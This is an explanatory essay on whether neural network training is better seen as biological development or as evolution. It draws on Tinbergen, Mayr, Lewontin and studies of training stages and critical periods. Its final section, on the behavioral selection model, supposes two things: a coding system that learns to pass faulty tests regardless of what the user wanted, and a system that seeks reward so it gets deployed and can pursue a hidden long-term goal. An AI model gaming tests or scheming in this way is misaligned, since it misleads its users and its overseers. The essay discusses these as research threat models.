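# Why the distinction between development and evolution breaks down for trained AI models

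## What do development and evolution mean in biology, and what happens when a model is trained?

In biology, development is the series of changes that one individual goes through, from fertilised egg through adulthood to death. Evolution is change in a lineage or population over many generations. Biologists also call these two histories ontogeny and phylogeny. Most animal traits have both, and biologists study them in different ways. For example, they raise young sparrows in silence or with recordings to learn how a sparrow acquires its song, and compare related species to learn how sparrow song evolved.

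Neural networks are the computer programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that training sets. Some researchers describe training as the network's development, others compare it to evolution, and sometimes the same paper does both. Which description is right depends on how biologists distinguish development from evolution, and on what happens to the weights during training.

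### Tinbergen's four questions and Mayr's two kinds of cause

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, argued in 1963 that "why does the animal do that?" is really four questions. Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a textbook chapter, illustrates them with birdsong. The first is about mechanism. A bird sings because the changing length of the day has altered its hormone levels or, more immediately, because air is passing through its singing organ. The second is about development. In many songbirds, a young male learns his song by listening to adults and practising until his own matches. The third is about function, or how singing helps the bird survive and reproduce, which it does by attracting mates and keeping rivals away. The fourth is about evolutionary history, or what earlier forms the behaviour took in the bird's ancestors.

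These answers do not compete. Evidence that a young bird copies its song from its neighbours does not refute the claim that song spread because it attracts mates. Mechanism and development concern the individual, while function and evolutionary history, or phylogeny, concern the population it comes from. Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen* reports that two primatologists, Bergman and Beehner, also separate the questions by timescale. They assign mechanism to the instant, development to the lifespan and phylogeny to evolutionary time, and treat current function as a consequence.

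Two years before Tinbergen's paper, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew a simpler distinction. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at a summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. A cold air mass had arrived that day, and the shortening days had already made the bird ready to migrate. Mayr called these the proximate causes. But the warbler also eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to cold air and shortening days. The screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and does not migrate. The lack of winter food and the genetic disposition are the ultimate causes, which natural selection built into the bird over thousands of generations.

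Mayr thought that many disputes in biology came from confusing proximate and ultimate causes. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to leave the water. Loeb was right about the thyroid, but he had identified a proximate cause, which doesn't rule out the older explanation.

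Development and learning both fall on the proximate side of Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. In his terms, the fertilised egg carries a program in its DNA. The functional biologist asks how an individual decodes the program, and the evolutionary biologist asks how the program came to be as it is. Programs differ in how much they leave to learning. Young cowbirds are raised by foster parents of another species, yet once independent they seek out other cowbirds without ever having seen one. A newly hatched goose follows the first moving object it meets, because it inherits only a capacity to learn which companion to follow. Mayr held that even when an animal learns, the program limits what it can learn, at what age, and how long the memory lasts. Biologists have since disputed how cleanly proximate and ultimate causes can be separated, but they still use the distinction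 to organise much of the field.

### Stars, giraffes and beetles

Mayr's distinction is about explanations, but the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew another about the process of change itself. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), he observed that every theory of historical change before Darwin had been transformational, meaning that a collection changes because each of its members changes. Astronomers still explain the stars this way. Each star enters a long stable phase, swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and burns out. The history of all the stars is the sum of these individual histories.

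Darwin's theory was variational. Members of a population differ, some kinds persist while others disappear, and the population changes even if no member does. Suppose a field holds fifty green beetles and fifty brown ones, and birds eat forty of the green and ten of the brown. The share of brown beetles rises from 50 to 80 percent, although no beetle has changed colour. If the survivors' young resemble their parents, the next generation will also be mostly brown.

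When some of the beetles survive because of their colour, this is selection. In selection, variants persist or reproduce at different rates because of what they do, and they pass on what made the difference. Proportions can also shift by luck, which biologists call drift. So selection is only one kind of variational change, and a process can sort variants without being selective.

In Darwin's scheme, the source of new variants is also separate from the process that sorts them. Lewontin explained that mutations have causes, but are random in the sense that those causes operate without regard to what the organism needs. He added that, as far as anyone knew, the evolution of living things was the only historical process with this variational form.

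Lamarck's theory of evolution, which came before Darwin's, was transformational. He thought giraffes' necks grew longer because every giraffe stretched towards the treetops, lengthened its own neck a little, and passed the change to its offspring. The theory is false of giraffes, but it is coherent, and it shows that a species could evolve over many generations without sorting.

Transformation does not have to follow a fixed plan. A process can depend heavily on its environment and still be development. Older theories assumed that development followed such a plan and that the outside world only started the process. Lewontin rejected this assumption for real organisms. Genes, environment and chance affect their development at every moment. For example, a fruit fly of the normal genotype grows about 1,100 light-receptor cells in its eye at 15°C but only 750 at 30°C.

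### Five contrasts that coincide in animals

Put together, the ideas of Tinbergen, Mayr and Lewontin yield at least five separate contrasts between development and evolution.

| | Development | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One individual | A population or lineage |
| How it changes | By transformation: the individual itself becomes different | By sorting: the proportions of variants shift |
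| What becomes of the change | The individual's death ends it | Offspring inherit it |
| How long it takes | One lifetime | Many generations |
| What it explains | How a trait works and arises in the individual (proximate) | Why the population has the trait (ultimate) |

In animals, the distinctions in the table mostly line up because of how inheritance works. A horse that pulls a plough grows stronger over months or years. This change to its muscles happens in one horse and ends with it, because nothing carries the effect of the work back into the DNA that its foals will receive. Mayr called the inheritance of acquired characteristics "quite unthinkable" on this model. If what individuals acquire cannot accumulate across generations, lasting genetic adaptation has to come from the sorting of inherited differences, which takes a population and many generations. An explanation of why horses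 have the muscles they have must then refer to that population.

The fit is imperfect even among animals, since a learned song can outlive the singer when younger birds copy it. The rows are also logically independent. Lamarck's giraffes fall on the evolution side for what changes, inheritance and duration, but on the development side for how the change comes about. So where inheritance works differently than it does in horses, there is no reason to expect a process to fall on the same side of every row.

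### What happens in a training run

Modern language models are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers choose the data and the network's layout, meaning the number of weights and how the calculations connect, but they do not choose the values of the weights. The weights start at random values, and the untrained network treats all tokens as about equally likely.

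Training then repeats a short cycle. The computer draws a batch of text from the data, and the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. Because the text contains the right answers, a formula can turn these probabilities into a measure of error, called the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. An untrained network choosing among 50,000 tokens gives that token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so the loss is about 10.8. If the probability rises to one half, the loss falls to about 0.7.

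Next the computer works out the gradient of the loss. This is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its entry should therefore lower the loss. In symbols:

θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L(θ) for the loss with those weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient, and θ' for the weights after the update. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a paper on the limits of language models in science, uses an estimate from a small batch of data instead of the exact gradient, as practitioners do, because computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the whole training set for every step. Practical training programs add refinements to this basic subtraction, such as averaging over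 recent gradients.

In a toy network with one weight, θ, and a loss of (θ − 3)², the best weight is 3. If training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first gradient is −6, and the update moves the weight to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, and the next update moves the weight to 1.08. The loss falls from 9 to 5.76 and then to 3.69. Each update starts from the result of the previous one and overwrites it. A large language model goes through the same procedure with billions of weights, and its final weights are a file that anyone with access can copy exactly.

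Language models usually go through more than one phase of training. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. According to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), written for policymakers, the model learns from a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and repeats its predictions across billions or trillions of examples. The model gains most of its knowledge of language and the world in this phase.

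Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, on much less data than pretraining. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), an essay on AI and brain science, describes two common steps. In one, people write prompts with ideal responses, and the model trains on those. This step can use the same loss as pretraining, so that only the data and the starting weights differ. In the other, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the ones people prefer more probable. The goal is now to produce preferred responses rather than to match a text, but training still changes the weights a little at a time.

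In-context learning does not change a model's weights. If a prompt gives invented names for four colours and then asks for a sentence about a sunset, the model will use the invented names correctly. The names are only in the prompt, and the model adapts to them through the calculations its fixed weights perform. If the next prompt leaves the names out, the model cannot use them. Researchers use the term in-weight learning for storing information in the weights during training, which keeps it available whatever the prompt contains.

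### Tinbergen's table for machines

The best-known attempt to apply biology's scheme to artificial systems came before most people had used a language model. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), written by researchers in computer science, biology, economics and psychology, proposed that scientists study machines as they study animals, by observation and experiment, and ask Tinbergen's four questions about them. Its examples were mostly trading programs, driverless cars and product recommendation systems.

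The concept of mechanism applies easily to machines, where it means whatever in the algorithm and its surroundings produces the behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues used "development" for the ways a machine acquires a behaviour. An engineer may build the behaviour in through a design choice, such as the learning rate, or shape it by choosing the training data. A machine may also acquire behaviour from its own experience, as when a trading program learns odd short-term strategies from the market's response to its earlier trades.

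Rahwan and colleagues explained function and evolution by looking outside the machine, to people and institutions. A behaviour has a function if it serves somebody well enough for machines of that kind to become more common. For instance, successful trading strategies spread when their developers change employers or when rivals work out how they operate. Evolution covers the longer history in which programmers reuse old algorithms in new settings, so that early choices constrain later ones, much as the bones of the human hand still reflect the fin of a fish. Firms share code and training data, while patents and privacy laws limit what others may copy. The researchers stressed that the parallel with animals is loose. Most animals have two parents and receive their inheritance once, whereas algorithms pass between developers in many ways and are designed with an aim.

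*Concept 1*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development page describing the programme of a research centre on machine behaviour, still organises the field by Tinbergen's four questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, extends the approach to language models, whose behaviour in the simplest case is the text they produce. *Position* (2026) appeals to Tinbergen in arguing for direct study of how AI systems behave.

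The division is workable for driverless cars, though software updates fall on both sides of it. Rahwan and colleagues listed upgrades that designers send to a machine after its release under development, and the spread of an improvement to millions of cars by software update under evolution. Both listings are defensible, since a single update changes each car and the whole fleet. But unlike with horses, the individual and the population then change in one event, by the same means.

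Training is harder to classify, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list it under development but give examples in which it plays the role of evolution. When they restated the four questions for researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, they put training data and training methods under development, with in-context learning as an example of change over the machine's "lifetime". They used evolution to mean the market forces and technical trends that decide which kinds of model dominate. But they also describe some work by McCoy and colleagues as more "evolutionary", and that work explains a language model's behaviour by the task it trained on. Given a simple cipher to decode, the model tends towards words that were probable in its training text. McCoy and colleagues trace this to next-word prediction, much as a biologist traces an animal's habits to the pressures on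 its ancestors. He, Achterberg and colleagues also compare the loss that engineers specify as the standard for a network with the production of offspring as the standard for a brain.

This looks to me less like carelessness than like a real feature of training.

In biology, selection among many individuals fits animals' traits to a standard, reproductive success. Development then builds each individual from what it inherits as a result of that selection. In a training run, the standard is the loss, and the same updates both build the individual model and fit it to that standard.

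A good explanation of why a chatbot gives polite, complete answers is that human raters preferred such answers and a long series of updates made them more probable. Like an ultimate explanation, this one appeals to past success by a standard, but all the events in it happened to one set of weights. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a model's training history in this way to determine when its output counts as a success. On the account it uses, an outcome is successful if outcomes of that sort helped, in the past, to create or reinforce the disposition behind it. For example, a frog that snaps at a dark speck fails if the speck is not a fly, because catching nutritious flies is what stabilised the snapping.

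Classifying training as development correctly treats it as a change in one individual, since training changes the weights of a single model. But it leaves too little to explain under function and evolution. Markets, patents and shared code can explain why firms build so many models of a certain type, but not why any one model's weights predict text so well. In an animal, such a close fit would be the result of selection.

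## In what sense is gradient descent a developmental process?

Gradient descent is developmental in the sense that it changes one persisting set of weights, with each update starting where the last one ended. A tadpole likewise remains the same individual as it becomes a frog, although its body changes greatly.

These two features are not enough to make a process developmental. Lewontin's stars have them, and so does the toy network with one weight. Each update to that network removes a fifth of the remaining distance between its weight and the best value, 3. After 50 updates, runs that started at 0 and 10 are within 0.0002 of each other, so the final weight barely depends on where the run started.

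Animal development depends more on its history. Lewontin described it in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* as a process in which the effect of an event depends on what has already happened, so the exact order of events is critical. If biologists give certain strains of fruit fly a heat shock during one four-hour period, the wing veins form in a different pattern. The same shock before or after that period leaves the veins normal, though it may change something else, such as eye size.

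A developmental process should therefore meet two further criteria. The timing and order of events should affect the outcome, and later structures should depend on earlier ones. Experiments can test whether training meets these criteria.

### Training as lifetime learning

People who write about the safety of advanced AI often compare gradient descent to natural selection, because both are automatic searches that improve something a little at a time. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that this matches training with the wrong biological process. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Byrnes compares the program code to the human genome, training to learning within a lifetime, and the trained model to the way an adult thinks and acts. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution.

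Byrnes's main reason is that learning algorithms are better suited to human design than to automatic search. Search suits a program that takes little compute to run but is too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but they rest on a few simple principles, and people invented all the well-known algorithms. Byrnes offered this as a forecast of how engineers would build AGI. The matching of levels does not depend on the forecast, since any training run begins with a learning algorithm that somebody has already chosen.

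CuriousApe11 (2023) similarly wrote in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, that natural selection adjusts the brain's layout, starting state and learning rules, whereas engineers set all of these for a network before gradient descent begins. Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but noted that others, including Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

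If that school is right, a newborn's brain already contains much of what a network has to get from training, so training does some of what evolution did for us. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training a network from scratch may be more like a simulation of evolution than like an adult learning a new concept.

An infant is a fairer comparison for a neural network than an adult is. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, propose that human babies stay helpless for so long because they are doing something like pretraining, building general representations that make later learning easier. Yet they also cite anatomical and brain-imaging studies showing that the newborn brain is surprisingly mature, so although infants may learn as a network does in pretraining, they do not start from anything like random weights.

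There is some evidence that children and networks develop in similar ways. In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023), Binz and Endres gave networks different amounts of data about objects that hide or support one another. With more data, the networks acquired the physical concepts in the same order as children. This evidence is weak, because any learner might master the easier concepts first.

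### Stages in a small language model

If later structures depend on earlier ones, training should pass through stages, and a stage has to be more than a convenient division of a smooth curve. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in a very small language model. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads, which let it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

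The loss of this model does not show clear boundaries, so Hoogland and colleagues tracked how much freedom the weights had around their current values. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount, ε, of the current loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with a loss of w², the allowed values run from −√ε to √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights leave performance alone, and the researchers also treat it as a measure of how complex the model is.

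They estimated λ at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They then smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the curve went flat. A stage is therefore the period between two of these flat points, and the change within it can be gradual. To test whether the stages were meaningful, they compared them with separate measurements of what the model could do and how its heads behaved.

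| Updates | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns to predict the next token from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token, and λ falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads learn to find earlier occurrences of the current token, and in-context learning improves |
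| 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The heads in the third and fourth rows belong to one mechanism, the induction circuit. If a text contains "the cat" and "the" appears again later, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". A first-layer head records which token came before each token, and a second-layer head uses that record to find what followed "the" last time. These heads began to exchange information between 900 and 6,500 updates, before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs or in where the heads attended. This is good evidence for development in the demanding sense, because a later structure uses an earlier one.

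The flat points alone would be poor evidence for the stages, because any curve that rises and falls has some, and their positions here depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve, how often they save checkpoints and how flat they require the curve to be. The stronger evidence is that the stages agree with the other measurements, except for the last stage, which lacks this support. The first four stages appeared in all five runs from different seeds. The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, which weights in mid-training have not usually reached, though the estimates were stable in practice. Hoogland and colleagues present the model as a case study and do not claim that larger networks go through the same stages.

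Development can also make a model worse at some things. The researchers trained a second, even smaller transformer to work out a numerical rule from examples in its prompt. It acquired this ability within 40,000 updates. Over the next 280,000, it kept improving on typical examples but got worse on examples with unusually large numbers.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) returned to the small language model and made the comparison with embryos explicit. They used a quantity called susceptibility to measure how each of the model's 16 attention heads affects each prediction. If small changes to a head's weights that damage the model overall also tend to make a particular next token less probable, the head normally helps to predict that token. If such changes tend to make the token more probable, the head normally suppresses it. Each token in its context gets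 16 susceptibilities, and a program called UMAP turns them into a point on a flat map, with similar cases close together.

After 900 updates the map is long and thin, and different types of token are mixed together. The types separate rapidly between 900 and 9,000 updates, both on the map and in curves of each type's average susceptibility. Tokens that complete a repeated phrase form a "belly" as the induction circuit develops. Spaces and line breaks move out into a "spacing fin", which earlier studies of the model had missed. Wang and colleagues associate the fin with counting space tokens. Maps from four seeds look much alike.

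The maps show a new structure, but they aren't enough to establish whether the network changed in steps. They cover only four moments, after 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 updates, which the researchers chose because they were the ends of stages they had already defined. The comparison to anatomy is also inexact, because an embryo's cells are parts of the embryo, while each point on the map is a token in its context. The "body plan" therefore shows how the network treats its data.

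### Critical periods

A more direct test of whether timing matters is to disturb training at different moments, as biologists did with the heat-shocked flies. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tried this on networks that sort photographs into ten categories. They imitated a cataract by shrinking each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After some number of epochs, or passes through the training images, they switched to clear images and trained for another 160 epochs. By the end, the network had seen as many clear images as one trained without the blur. But if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network made many more errors, up to three times as many.

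Next they applied the blur for only 40 epochs and varied when it began. The damage peaked around epoch 30, in the phase when a network trained without blur improves fastest, and a later blur did little or no harm. Kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days show a similar peak in sensitivity.

The networks did recover from training on upside-down images or scrambled labels, and pure noise did less lasting damage than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns, falsely, that images contain no fine detail, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about images. The damage also depended on the network, and adding layers increased it. Similarly, heat shock alters the wing veins of Lewontin's flies only in some genotypes.

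*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later reproduced much of the effect in networks that can only compute linear functions, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one network design. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies placed the critical period early in training without identifying the epoch, and proposes a way to locate it during training.

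The claim that the damage is permanent has held up less well. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and got the same pattern. Engineers often reduce the learning rate during training, and in this setup it fell by 3 percent per epoch, to about a sixth of its original value after 60 epochs. When Pawlak reset the rate at the switch to clear images, most of the damage disappeared.

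The falling learning rate cannot fully explain the critical period, because Achille and colleagues also found one with a constant rate. Still, an engineer can reopen the period by resetting the rate, while a biologist has no comparable way to undo development in a fly whose wing has already formed. Resetting did not always work as well, though. When Pawlak corrupted the images in only some categories, the network went on confusing categories afterwards, and resetting the rate helped less.

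Early blur can also help a network learn. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* found that a brief period of blurred images at the start of training gave a network a lasting advantage in learning basic categories. It suggests that poor eyesight may help human infants in the same way.

Language models fit the idea of a critical period less well. People who begin a second language after childhood usually learn it less thoroughly, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu et al., 2024) trained models on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English, and varied when the models saw each language. Models that saw English second learned it at least as well as models that saw both languages from the start. They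 also forgot most of their first language once training on it stopped, and eight times as much training on each language did not prevent the loss. Both human patterns appeared only when the researchers added a penalty for changing weights that had mattered for the first language.

Constantinescu and colleagues began the second language with a fresh optimiser, the part of the training program that determines the size of each update, and this may have contributed to their result. If the fresh optimiser also restored a high learning rate, Pawlak's experiment suggests that it could have hidden a critical period. The order of training still mattered greatly in these models, but the language learned last had the advantage.

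Text may also be the wrong place to look for critical periods, since *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) points out that infants first encounter language as speech. *Lost but not erased* (2026) compares speech models with international adoptees, who lose their first language in childhood and quickly learn another. The models kept traces of a forgotten language, mostly in the low-level representations that the rest of the network builds on. This fits the image experiments, in which blurring, which changes fine detail, had a lasting effect but turning pictures upside down did not.

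### An evolutionary argument for studying one model's history

If early events leave traces in a finished model, researchers who examine only the finished model may misread them. Saphra (2023), in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, argues this by analogy with evolution. Europeans once believed that a nesting bird fed a cuckoo chick out of hospitality, and it would have been hard to see that the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. Saphra thinks researchers make a similar mistake when they find a suggestive pattern in a trained network and assume that the network uses it. The pattern might be a vestige, like the human tailbone, that is no longer useful, or a side effect that never was.

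Saphra recommends running the same analysis on checkpoints from throughout training. For example, when Saphra's team trained text classifiers from different seeds, the finished models fell into clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. The runs might have become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. The team could not tell from the final weights which had happened. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some other models crossed to the better cluster.

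Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally biological evolution. The history that checkpoints record is developmental because it belongs to a single model. A leftover feature in a trained model is therefore more like a navel than a tailbone. Biologists need ancestors with tails to explain a tailbone, but a navel is left over from something the same individual used before birth. The advice about checkpoints still holds, since it requires only that earlier training left traces in the model. Saphra adds that causal claims need interventions as well as observation, and the blur experiments are such interventions.

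### Programmes, adulthood and error

Development does not require a programme that fixes the outcome, so training can still count as development even though nothing in a network's random starting weights specifies the finished model. Lewontin denied that embryos follow inherited instructions of this kind. At a symposium in 1982, a leading molecular biologist suggested that a large enough computer could in principle compute an organism from its complete DNA sequence. Lewontin replied that an organism does not compute itself from its DNA. The two sides of a fruit fly have the same genes and grow in the same surroundings, yet they usually differ in their number of large hairs because of random events in the cells.

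Part of the objection still holds, because a network's code and starting weights constrain the result much less than an egg constrains the animal it becomes. No disturbance has ever made a frog's egg develop into a chicken. When experimenters cut out the limb bud of an amphibian embryo, separate its cells, and put the reassembled lump back, a normal leg grows. Transformers, by contrast, can learn to handle language, images or protein folding, depending on the data. Even the regular order of stages in the small language model may depend as much on the statistics of text as on the network.

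Training also has no point at which the model becomes mature. Constantinescu and colleagues chose six epochs per language to balance computation against performance. A falling learning rate makes late changes small, which resembles maturity, but Pawlak reversed this effect with a single adjustment.

This contrast with animals is smaller than textbooks suggest, because animals keep developing until they die. Byrnes likewise points out that people keep updating what they know during a conversation, and compares a brain without such updates to an amnesiac's. But an animal becomes able to reproduce at some age regardless of what its keepers decide, and no event in a training run corresponds to that.

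The role of error in gradient descent is harder to reconcile with development. Lewontin gave the outside world a large part in shaping an organism, and his examples include feedback, such as certain bacteria that make the enzyme that splits lactose only when lactose is present. But lactose triggers this response without measuring how well the bacterium is doing, while every update in gradient descent is computed from a loss that measures the network's error.

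Gradient descent is more like animal learning than animal growth. A young songbird practising his song also changes in response to error, but the standard he uses is in his own memory, and evolution gave him the disposition to use it. Engineers choose a network's standard and apply it from outside. A wing grows without anyone scoring it, but gradient descent changes a network in whatever direction would have improved its last score. Biologists usually look for that dependence on success in selection.

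## In what sense is gradient descent a selection process?

Selection requires variants to sort among, as well as change that depends on success. In Lamarck's theory, giraffes changed because they could not reach the leaves, but this was not selection because nothing sorted among them.

A training run changes a single set of weights, so it isn't obvious what the variants would be. People who describe training as selection have had at least five candidates in mind: whole settings of the weights, parts of the network, patterns of thought, characters the model can imitate, and the answers it produces during reinforcement learning. Some of these fit the biological conditions for selection much better than others.

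### The conditions for selection

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), compares several short statements of these conditions. The best known, from Lewontin, requires that the members of a population vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The biologist John Endler added that the link between a trait and success must be consistent, which rules out differences due to luck.

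Godfrey-Smith sees no important difference between natural and artificial selection, so the fact that engineers choose a network's loss doesn't rule out selection. Selection also doesn't require random variation. It can act on variants that already tend towards what works, though it then explains less of the outcome.

Reproduction is harder to identify in training. Suppose a disease kills one type of individual faster than another, and nobody reproduces in the meantime. The proportions shift because of a real difference between the types, but Godfrey-Smith regards such culling as only part of natural selection. In training, the counterpart of reproduction would be anything that makes later variants resemble the earlier ones that succeeded.

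The resemblance does not have to come from exact copying. Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull argued that selection needs replicators, which pass on their structure largely intact, as genes do. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, answered that parents and offspring only have to be more alike than pairs picked at random. He also defined copying broadly, counting Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar and X helped produce Y in a way that accounts for the similarity. Copying can pass through other forms. When a young bird copies a song, the song goes from sound to a change in the bird's brain and back to sound.

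Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, asked whether one definition could cover gene-based evolution, the immune system and operant learning, in which an animal repeats behaviour that has been rewarded. Their definition requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, where the interaction determines which variants are copied more. The immune system fits well, because cells whose antibodies bind to an invader divide more, and the new cells vary slightly. Operant learning fits less easily, because when a rat presses a lever and gets food, the press isn't copied directly. It changes the rat's brain, which then produces more presses.

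If operant learning counts as selection, then selection can happen inside one animal during its lifetime. Even in biology, selection would then not require a population of organisms or many generations, and a single training run could involve selection as long as it contained variants to select from.

### Buckman's argument that training is evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman starts from the differences between networks and human learners. A language model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than any person reads. Fine-tuning needs a large dataset to teach a skill that a person can pick up from an explanation or a few examples. Fine-tuning on one skill can also wreck another, whereas human skills fade slowly. Networks have separate phases for training and use, but people learn all the time.

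Buckman argues that these differences disappear if gradient descent corresponds to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Like gradient descent, evolution is slow, draws on an enormous amount of ancestral experience and can lose old abilities. Each person then learns quickly from a stream of experience, much as a model adapts to its prompt. Buckman grants that the analogy is imperfect, because large models have more weights than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. Byrnes, by contrast, compared training to lifetime learning.

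The similarities Buckman lists concern how long training takes, how much data it uses and how much it leaves for later learning to do. None of them concerns sorting. If giraffes had evolved as Lamarck thought, their evolution would also have been slow and would also have equipped each newborn for life, without any sorting. His argument is a reason to group gradient descent with evolution in duration and inheritance, but it leaves open whether gradient descent is selective.

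He adds in a footnote that, under certain assumptions, natural selection moves the average trait in the direction that most improves fitness, as gradient descent would. But a population moves that way because some members leave more offspring than others, and an ordinary training run has no members that reproduce.

### Whole networks and parts of networks

Natural selection selects among organisms, so the closest counterpart in training would be a competition between whole settings of the weights. An ordinary run holds only one setting at a time. In the toy network, where the loss is (θ − 3)² and θ starts at 0, the computer calculates the gradient from that formula without testing any other weight. A selective method might make two copies with weights of −0.1 and 0.1, find that their losses are 9.61 and 8.41, and keep the second. Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, do something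 similar with many altered copies.

One could still treat each update as a birth, with the old weights as the parent and the new weights as the only offspring. This gives inheritance, because the new weights differ only slightly from the old ones, but it gives no differences in reproductive success, because every parent has exactly one offspring. Selection can act on directed variation, but in gradient descent the direction accounts for the whole change, leaving nothing for selection to explain.

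People select among weight settings when they decide which ones to keep. For example, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, saved versions of a model during reinforcement learning and kept the one from step 460 because it did best on a separate set of problems. This was a form of selection, but it was separate from the gradient descent that produced the versions.

The competition could instead take place between parts of one network. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018, popularized this idea. They trained small image-recognition networks, deleted the connections whose weights had ended up closest to zero, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. When they trained the reduced network, often less than a fifth of the original size, it matched the full network's accuracy. When they gave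 the same connections new random values, the reduced network learned more slowly and did worse. They concluded that a large network contains small ones that happen to start with suitable values, like winning tickets in a lottery.

Later experiments made it less plausible that training selects among subnetworks that exist from the start. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that with a better learning rate, new random weights worked as well as the original ones. In larger networks, Frankle and his collaborators could get the method to work only by resetting the weights to their values from a little way into training, rather than to their original values. Early training therefore had to shape the successful subnetwork first.

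Even the small networks don't meet the conditions for selection. Gradient descent changes the weights in the successful part along with all the others, and the researchers delete the rest only after training. Their experiment shows that the network could do without the deleted connections, but not that those connections had lost a competition.

### Patterns of thought

Some AI safety researchers describe training as a competition between ways of producing behaviour. They use this description, the behavioral selection model, to predict how an advanced AI system will act after training. The competing variants are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect what the system does in certain situations. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the system's actions, and training selects a pattern when its influence grows.

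Suppose engineers train a coding system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each test its program passes, and a few of the tests are wrong. One pattern in the system leads to code that does what the user wanted, and another leads to code that passes the tests, whether or not they are correct. Both earn the same reward on most tasks, but the second earns more when tests are faulty. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more probable, so it strengthens whatever produced them.

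The model is mainly useful for showing that very different motives could do equally well in training. A system might aim at reward itself. It might instead have an unrelated long-term goal and pursue reward because it expects high-scoring systems to be deployed, which would let it advance that goal. Or it might have a collection of habits that each lead to high reward in particular settings. All three systems could behave the same way during training and very differently afterwards.

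The model's proponents put more weight on this point in a later clarification. They also concede that the model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection on its motives, which might be the largest influence.

Cognitive patterns vary in ways that affect reward, and they persist because each update leaves most of the network's behaviour unchanged. But they are harder to count than brown beetles, because there is no agreed way to measure a pattern's influence. The proponents suggest removing a pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and measuring how much the probabilities of the system's actions change. They add that this may not identify anything meaningful.

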